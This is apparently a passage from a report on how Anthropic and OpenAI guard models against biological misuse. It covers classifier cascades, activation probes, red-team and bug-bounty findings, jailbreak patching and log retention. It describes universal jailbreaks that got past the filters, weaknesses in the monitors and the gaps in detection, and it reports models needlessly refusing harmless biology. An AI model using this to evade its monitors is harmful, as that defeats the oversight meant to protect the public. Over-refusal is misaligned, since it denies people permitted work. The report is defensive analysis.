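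That last figure means about 30 prompts got through. They would be of little use to an attacker if they came from many different jailbreaks that each worked once or twice, but 25 of them could have come from a single universal jailbreak that worked on all 25 questions. The block rate would be the same in both cases, so even a very high rate is limited evidence about universal jailbreaks, the threat Anthropic cared about most.

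### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and operate software for the user, in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk, meaning the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI was more cautious in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still chose to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, a threshold set by its Preparedness Framework, which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's policy. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry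 a model across it.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that rewarded finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who tried a version without refusals found it accurate and quick at gathering specialised knowledge. They also found mistakes that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, welcomed the High classification as a significant step.

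The classification soon became routine at OpenAI. The company gave it to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family it launched in August 2025. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models released in July 2026, including the smallest and cheapest.

### How OpenAI's monitors work in sequence

OpenAI began by sorting biological content into categories, and the most important were these:

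- **Weaponisation** is help that OpenAI considers unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. It includes work on vaccines and treatments.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology** covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

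OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, practical help with high-risk dual-use work. A fast classifier then checked every conversation for content related to biology and passed any it found to a slower reasoning model, which categorised the response and decided whether the user could see it. This arrangement, called a cascade, limits the slower check to a small part of the traffic, but the reasoning model never checks biology content that the classifier fails to recognise.

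The monitors scanned the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool use matters because an agent can retrieve or act on dangerous information before it writes any answer. OpenAI acknowledged that users might briefly see restricted material in a summary of the model's reasoning before the monitor blocked the answer, though it thought such summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous.

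OpenAI published accuracy figures for both monitors:

| Monitor | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among ordinary conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use content, among difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of what the topic classifier passed to the reasoning monitor was not biology. These errors were fairly harmless because the monitor could still let the answer through, so they only added computation. The reasoning monitor's mistakes matter more. It missed about one in six restricted examples, and about 35% of its flags were wrong.

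OpenAI deliberately made the reasoning monitor's test hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Neither error rate therefore describes ordinary use. The precision figure also depends on what share of the examples were restricted. The monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples if half the test set was restricted, but only about 5% if a tenth was. OpenAI said it had favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

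The company also tested the trained model without any monitors. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, leaving 12.1% for the monitors to catch. If the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of those, only about 2% of the prompts would get past both the model and the monitor. But this calculation assumes that the two fail independently. A request that disguises dangerous work as routine research could easily mislead both, so more than 2% could get through.

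### What testers found

Red-teamers confirmed that the layers could fail together. Sixteen biologists with experience testing OpenAI models made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal threshold for biological risk. For each of these 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was needlessly cautious.

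Britain's AISI found seven universal attacks on early versions of the system. AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the text of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's written reasoning. Its success suggests that the early safeguards depended partly on attackers not knowing the rules. OpenAI says it patched all seven and planned to share the updated system with AISI for further testing. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

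OpenAI also tested whether novices could get dangerous help through the guarded product. Participants took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, once with only search engines and once with the agent too. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and the average on anthrax was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, though it could have missed a smaller one.

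The company then used this result to argue that people were unlikely to gain much by extracting information piece by piece over many sessions. The quiz can't really support that claim, because attackers in OpenAI's own threat model persist for weeks or months, and an hour is too short to test that.

### OpenAI's filters in September 2026

OpenAI still used the same basic sequence more than a year later. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's topic classifiers partly use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Any one of these classifiers can send a conversation to the reasoning monitor. For some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses an answer partway through while a separate check determines whether to continue.

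The monitors now explicitly cover chemistry. The help that OpenAI restricts includes troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. Vetted organisations can get some of this help through a separate access programme. OpenAI's threat model has also expanded to include state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents alongside lone attackers and non-state groups. OpenAI's main concern at the High level is still a novice who asks persistently about a known pathogen.

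OpenAI published the following scores for the model alone, without monitors:

| Type of biology request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe responses | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe responses | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no unnecessary refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe responses to severe requests almost disappeared, but unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The company reports that Astra made fewer errors of both kinds in its general safety tests, so the change was less favorable for biologists than for users as a whole.

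SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Since harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, most of the people who noticed the change were probably making harmless requests.

OpenAI's figures are higher than SecureBio's even though OpenAI tested the model without its monitors. Adding monitors can only block more, so weaker safeguards can't explain the gap. SecureBio probably used different kinds of requests or wanted the model to refuse some requests that OpenAI allows. Some of the answers it counted as failures may also be more dangerous than others, as SecureBio noted when it tested the earlier model.

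### Comparing the systems

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope of live filters** | Biological weapons | Weaponisation and high-risk dual-use biology | Similar biological content, plus chemistry |
| **Point of action** | Requests and answers | Requests, tool use and final answers | Requests and answers, with a pause partway through some answers |
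| **Restricted content caught** | 98.3% of attacks collected from earlier testing | 83.8% of difficult examples (reasoning monitor only) | 82.9% of requests SecureBio wanted refused |
| **Errors on harmless content** | 17.9% of graduate-level biology questions blocked, rising to 21.5% after retraining | 35.3% of flags wrong on difficult examples | 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests refused |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems because the tests differed. Anthropic measured its filter mostly against known jailbreaks, which it could prepare for, while OpenAI filled its 2025 test with cases that had already fooled its monitor. For errors on harmless content, Anthropic reported a share of the exam questions in its retraining experiment, while OpenAI's 2025 figure is a share of flags. SecureBio's test is the only one in which an outside organisation measured both kinds of error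 for a complete system.

The difference in scope may also have been smaller in practice than the companies' stated aims suggested, and a virologist could have found either system hard to work with. OpenAI said it aimed to withhold detailed help with a broad range of dual-use biology, including vaccine research. Anthropic said it was targeting a narrow class of harmful information, but its filter blocked most of the practical virology questions in its coverage test.

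## Monitoring, patching and cheaper classifiers (2025 and 2026)

Determined testers have gotten at least some restricted answers from every system described so far, so developers expect to keep repairing their filters after release. Anthropic explained its repair process in the safeguards report it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The process begins when someone finds a weakness and ends when a retrained classifier goes into service. How well it protects the public depends largely on how quickly this happens.

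### How weaknesses come to light

Some reports come from a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who find flaws. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran one through HackerOne, using the new classifiers to guard an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It then set up a permanent programme for Opus 4 that researchers could apply to join. Participants try to get the system to answer a set of test questions. In 2025 rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with larger ones for methods that worked on more questions and drew better answers.

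Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 would pay a skilled person $520 an hour. It based this on its public challenge, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four did so on all eight. It estimated that those four each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Most people who try will earn far less. In a later test, 1,736 hours of attacks produced one serious finding. Even at a top reward of $35,000, that averages about $20 an hour, excluding smaller payments for partial results. Anthropic accepted that the programme would lose its value if a universal jailbreak became worth more to other buyers, and it planned to watch for such sales.

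The company also pays threat-intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The same firms look for leaked access keys, especially those of organisations that Anthropic has exempted from the filters.

Offline monitoring of stored conversations provides more leads. Anthropic also planned to run its monitors on the bounty participants' conversations. It knows these participants are attacking the system, so it can count how many the monitors detect. It can't do this with ordinary traffic, because nobody knows which users are attackers. However, bounty participants have little reason to hide from the monitors, so the count may overstate how well the monitors work.

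Any of these sources could miss a jailbreak that someone found and kept secret. Anthropic thought this unlikely to matter, because an attacker would have to find the weakness well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists who might report or publish it. Anthropic also argued that few people had much reason to look, since the filters covered only a few subjects and blocked customers could apply for an exemption. But this second argument undermines the first, which depends on many honest people looking. The second argument also became weaker in June 2026, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5 and gave many ordinary users a reason to look for a way round the filters.

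### From a report to a new classifier

Once staff have confirmed that a jailbreak works, they decide how urgent it is. Anthropic's 2025 report lists four considerations: how widely known the jailbreak is, how good and how general its answers are, what each possible repair would cost the company, and how it would affect legitimate users.

The usual fix is to retrain the classifier. One reported attack is not enough to train on, so Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it, a technique called jailbreak proliferation. Staff add the variations to the training data, train a new classifier and test it. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing one to two hours, but deploying the new classifier can add days. Anthropic said it could often complete the whole response in one to ten days. Its companion report on ASL-3 gave a less precise estimate of "days to weeks", depending on the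 severity of the threat. When an attack exposes a flaw in the system's design, the company expected to need weeks or months to develop a new defence.

Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Whether the forecast holds depends equally on how often people find such jailbreaks and how long Anthropic takes to fix them. If each fix takes five days, it holds only if they appear no more than once every 25 to 50 days. If each fix takes ten days, they can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days.

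Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, split by date into an older and a newer half. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. As noted earlier, this retraining cut the success rate of attacks about twentyfold. Splitting by date was sensible, because developers have to train on past attacks and face future ones. But both halves came from the same programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outsiders would. Anthropic acknowledged that the gain is smaller for attacks unlike those in the training data.

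The test also showed why a developer has to check each patch for new false positives. False positives on graduate-level biology questions rose by a fifth in one round of retraining, and five successive patches with the same proportional effect would multiply them by about 2.5. Staff can counter this by adding harmless examples along with the harmful ones from a jailbreak report, but they have to find the harmless examples themselves.

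Retraining a classifier doesn't help if the classifier isn't running. In 2025, Anthropic decided to treat an outage of its output classifier as somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available, and it expected outages to be rare. But its blocking classifiers went eleven months without running on contractor platforms before the gap was noticed.

### The patch of June 2026

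The best-documented repair so far concerned cybersecurity rather than biology. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Their report led to a US export-control order, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

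Eighteen days passed between the order and the announcement, much longer than the one to ten days given in the 2025 report. This delay is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier, because the company was also reviewing the evidence with the government.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and comes from the company that built the classifier. A block rate is also a poor measure of how well a classifier stops someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. A hundred attempts would also trigger many flags that a monitor could find.

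The patch added a classifier without changing what Fable 5 can do. The model can still identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but the classifier recognises the request and reroutes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. A different technique with the same aim might therefore need another patch. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive when it was first released, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

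Anthropic did not think the original finding was serious. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration code. It classed the technique as a minor jailbreak, one that reached only content the filter blocks as a safety margin. The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to rank jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

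- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already available, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of it.

Anthropic's 2025 list of considerations did not explicitly include capability gain, which would have lowered the score of the Amazon finding. Capability gain may be harder to apply as a criterion in biology. Staff can run exploit code on several models and compare the results within hours, but they can't check a method for growing a virus that way. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the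 clock and opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

### Judging the whole exchange

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, is an example of the slower kind of repair, in which the developer changes the design. The first system had two classifiers, and neither was given the whole conversation. Some harmful exchanges are hard to recognise without reading both sides together, and red-teamers had found attacks that exploited this.

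Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such attacks damaged the model's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A jailbreak that cuts the model's accuracy by more than half is of limited use to a novice. But the gap between the two results suggested that somebody could probably find an attack that did less damage, so the researchers did not want to rely on this loss of accuracy for protection.

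Their solution was an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the request. The system stores its computations on the earlier part of the conversation, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess it for each batch. The researchers' existing input classifier worked well in this role, so they didn't need a new training method.

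Red-teamers found two serious weaknesses in this system in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries against the two-classifier design. The rate fell by more than half, but with so few findings, a difference at least this favourable to the new design would occur by chance about one time in four if the two designs were equally strong.

The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now read every answer instead of the small output classifier. Anthropic still needed a way to avoid running the larger model on everything.

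### A cheap screen before an expensive check

The researchers adopted a cascade, which OpenAI already used. A classifier that needs little compute screens first and passes anything it flags to a second classifier that needs more. Only the second can block an answer, so the first can be set to flag more readily, even if that causes more false alarms.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the screen costs 1% of the main model's compute and escalates 5% of the traffic, and that the second stage costs 50% of the main model's compute whenever it runs. The average cost is

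1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

of the main model's compute. Running the second stage on everything would cost 50%, about 14 times as much.

The saving comes at the price of some missed attacks. If the screen catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those it receives, the pair catches

0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

Of every 1,000 harmful exchanges, the screen misses 20 and the second stage misses another 49. A harmful exchange escapes if either classifier misses it, whereas a request had to get past every layer of the defences described earlier. The pair therefore catches fewer harmful exchanges than the second stage would if it read everything.

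The same multiplication reduces how often honest users are blocked. If the screen escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A developer who wants to catch more attacks can let the screen escalate more exchanges. If the screen caught 99.5% of attacks by escalating 10% of traffic, the two stages together would catch 94.5% and the average cost would rise to 6%.

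The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built used a screen that cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Red-teamers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. The screen accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it still processed all traffic, so any further large saving would have to come from the screen.

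OpenAI's screen flags biology of any kind, whereas Anthropic trained its screen to recognise harmful exchanges. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, but OpenAI's approach will send nearly all of a working biologist's conversations to the second stage.

### Probes that read the model's activations

The replacement for the screen was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations and not its text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to produce its answer, so reusing them costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

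zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ lists the activations at token t from all the model's layers, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. A higher score zₜ marks the exchange as more harmful at that point. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not give an otherwise harmless answer a high score. They estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

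Training raised a problem that the first output classifier had also faced. Each example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and the probe has to judge the opening before it has seen the rest. Standard training would penalise it for calling that opening harmless. The researchers therefore gave each token's penalty a weight proportional to

exp(z̄ₜ ÷ τ)

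where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ is a setting that they fixed at 1. A token with a score of +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe pays almost nothing for treating a harmless opening as harmless, even if the exchange later turns harmful. If it confidently raises an alarm in an exchange that is harmless throughout, it pays heavily. That suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made the probe miss more attacks.

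The researchers compared the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. The probe did better than the small classifier previously used as the first-stage screen, and almost as well as the larger second-stage classifier. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two conventional classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes and is therefore more useful as a second check.

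Anthropic adds that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. That is plausible, but a comparison on collected attacks can't establish it, because nobody designed those attacks to deceive the probe.

When the researchers set the probe and the conventional classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

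In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates the exchanges that score above a threshold. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads each of these, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still counts after escalation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an exchange a score of +1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The final score is −0.8, or about 31%. A harmless virology question with a high probe score therefore needs a lower classifier score to pass than one with a low probe score.

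### How the combined system performed

Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores live conversations without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

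| Design | Compute (two-classifier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers' main reported result is a more than 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. Compared with the older two-classifier design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the two-classifier design and is unrelated to the 3.5% in the invented example. The saving is large in both comparisons, and it is the paper's best-supported result because a developer can measure compute directly.

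The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% it reported in early 2025 to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the two-classifier design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. Adding the probe increased refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, or about 140 more per million queries, but cut compute eightfold. All four rates are averages across all subjects, and the paper gives no separate rate for biology.

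Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. Their rewards rose with the number of questions answered, and they could earn a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail given by a model without safeguards. The earlier prototype test had offered little incentive to seek such detailed answers. The researchers report that no attack elicited answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, as judged by a language model using a checklist.

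The one serious weakness was an attack that, after 30 hours of work, got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, so this attack could count. The claim that nobody found one is true only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight.

The paper also calls this the most robust of the four systems. Its rate of one weakness in 198,000 queries is the lowest in the table, but if the final system were no stronger than the exchange classifier, chance would produce a result at least this good about half the time. The questions, rewards and main model also changed between tests. Testers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries across the three newer designs, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. The data suggest that Anthropic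 cut the cost greatly without making the system much weaker, but they do not show that adding the probe made it stronger.

Nobody in the bounty programme got a full set of answers from the cascade that had no probe, but expert red-teamers working separately found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty result therefore depends on who took part and how long they were willing to work. Specialists with better tools may succeed where the bounty hunters failed.

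Few independent results are public. Cunningham and colleagues thank Britain's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report what any of them found. Such results can be very informative. AISI, for example, reported seven universal attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's early safeguards. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June patch, but that work concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures.

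### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

A live classifier can check an exchange without keeping it. Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which exchanges were not stored. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a system that analyses prompts and responses but does not store them.

That rules out most offline monitoring, because a monitor can connect messages from different sessions or accounts only if someone has kept them. Detecting stolen credentials also depends on stored messages, since a thief's requests may look ordinary until a monitor compares them with the account owner's usual activity. Stored conversations also let staff who learn of a jailbreak search for earlier uses of it.

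Anthropic therefore began to require data storage for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that from 9 June 2026 the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them. The rule covers Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, and later models of similar ability. Customers who insisted on zero retention could keep using older models.

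The threat that Anthropic described in 2025 was a non-expert who consults the model for weeks or months. If the project lasts longer than 30 days, a monitor with a 30-day window can see only part of it at once. The monitor has to flag something suspicious within that window so that investigators can preserve the record. A longer window would help detection, but it would also leave more confidential material within reach of a thief or a curious employee.

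### Moving the logs to the customer

The new rule was awkward for banks, hospitals, law firms and drug companies, which often have legal duties about who may see their data. After customers complained, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It separates the automated search for misuse from data storage and from human review of what the search finds.

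Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. They alert the customer to anything they find, and the customer's staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation. Customers can choose their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for these options, though the cloud provider bills for storage.

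Customers do gain privacy, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be able to read privileged legal documents or confidential drug-safety reports whenever a monitor raised a false alarm, and most alarms are false when misuse is rare. Customers still have to trust Anthropic's automated systems, which must read the content to analyse it.

In some cases detection may also improve. A drug company's own security team can find out within minutes whether the user in a flagged conversation works on an approved vaccine project, while Anthropic's reviewers would see only the text. The arrangement also adds monitoring for some customers who would have stayed on zero retention if they could.

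The arrangement may weaken detection in other ways. Help Net Security notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank has people for this, but they are more likely to recognise a stolen password than a dangerous virology experiment. The arrangement also relies on the customer wanting to find misuse. That is a reasonable expectation when a dishonest employee is misusing the employer's account, but it fails if the people who receive the alerts are involved or would prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Detection therefore depends heavily on which organisations Anthropic accepts.

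The arrangement could also slow repairs to the classifiers. Monitoring was meant to give Anthropic examples of successful jailbreaks and wrongly blocked requests, which staff need for retraining. If only the customer's employees read the flagged conversations, Anthropic will learn less unless the customer reports back, and the announcement sets out no duty to report. It also does not explain whether the automated systems can connect suspicious activity at one customer with activity at another, which matters if an attacker uses credentials stolen from several organisations.

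OpenAI faced the same conflict between privacy and monitoring. It introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls the policy Private Safety Processing.

Anthropic planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offers eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal business use. Live classifiers still check all of this traffic, but until the new system is in place, there are no stored records to check for patterns across sessions.

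## How much models help, and whom the filters are meant to stop (February to June 2026)

How broad a filter should be depends on whom the model helps. If models mainly help novices make known weapons, a filter can be limited to weapons instructions and won't affect most biologists. If models mainly help trained scientists, such a filter will miss much of the dangerous help, because they may never need to ask for weapons instructions. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much models help novices, and their results seemed to conflict. By June, Anthropic was also worried about models helping experts.

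### A trial in a working laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM is a large language model). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much unfiltered models could help and did not test how well filters would limit that help.

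The work simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and get cells to produce virus particles. They received goals but no protocols, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

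Four people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

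The partial results were somewhat better for the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17.

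After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimate that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 (no effect), and the researchers put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, but a very large one looks unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

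### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

Some readers took the trial as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work, still keeps novices from making a virus. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that reading. But in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had frequently given wrong advice.

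Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on a step that requires no laboratory skill. Before assembling the plasmids, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method.

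That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that 41% may be too high, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, about half of those who requested materials began their last attempt with a plan that could not work.

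The distinction matters for filters because a new model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can improve someone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. The estimate of 1.42 may therefore be too low for current models, though better advice would raise the success rate only as far as novices could carry it out.

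### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Participants worked only on computers ("in silico"), not in a laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically completed one long task each, either with models or without. The study used eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

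Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Expert virologists without models had scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

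The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the group without them scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). All participants had received the scientific paper describing the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, finding the paper. If so, some of the gain on other tasks may have come from faster searching.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder this kind of use. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because participants were answering test questions, many of which a filter might properly allow, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the first model with Anthropic's new classifiers.

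The study has other weaknesses. The results on the written tasks come from only ten people, and all participants knew whether they were using a model. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, provided several of the study's authors and took part in the later transcript analysis, so the evidence for larger gains comes partly from one organisation.

### Why both results can be right

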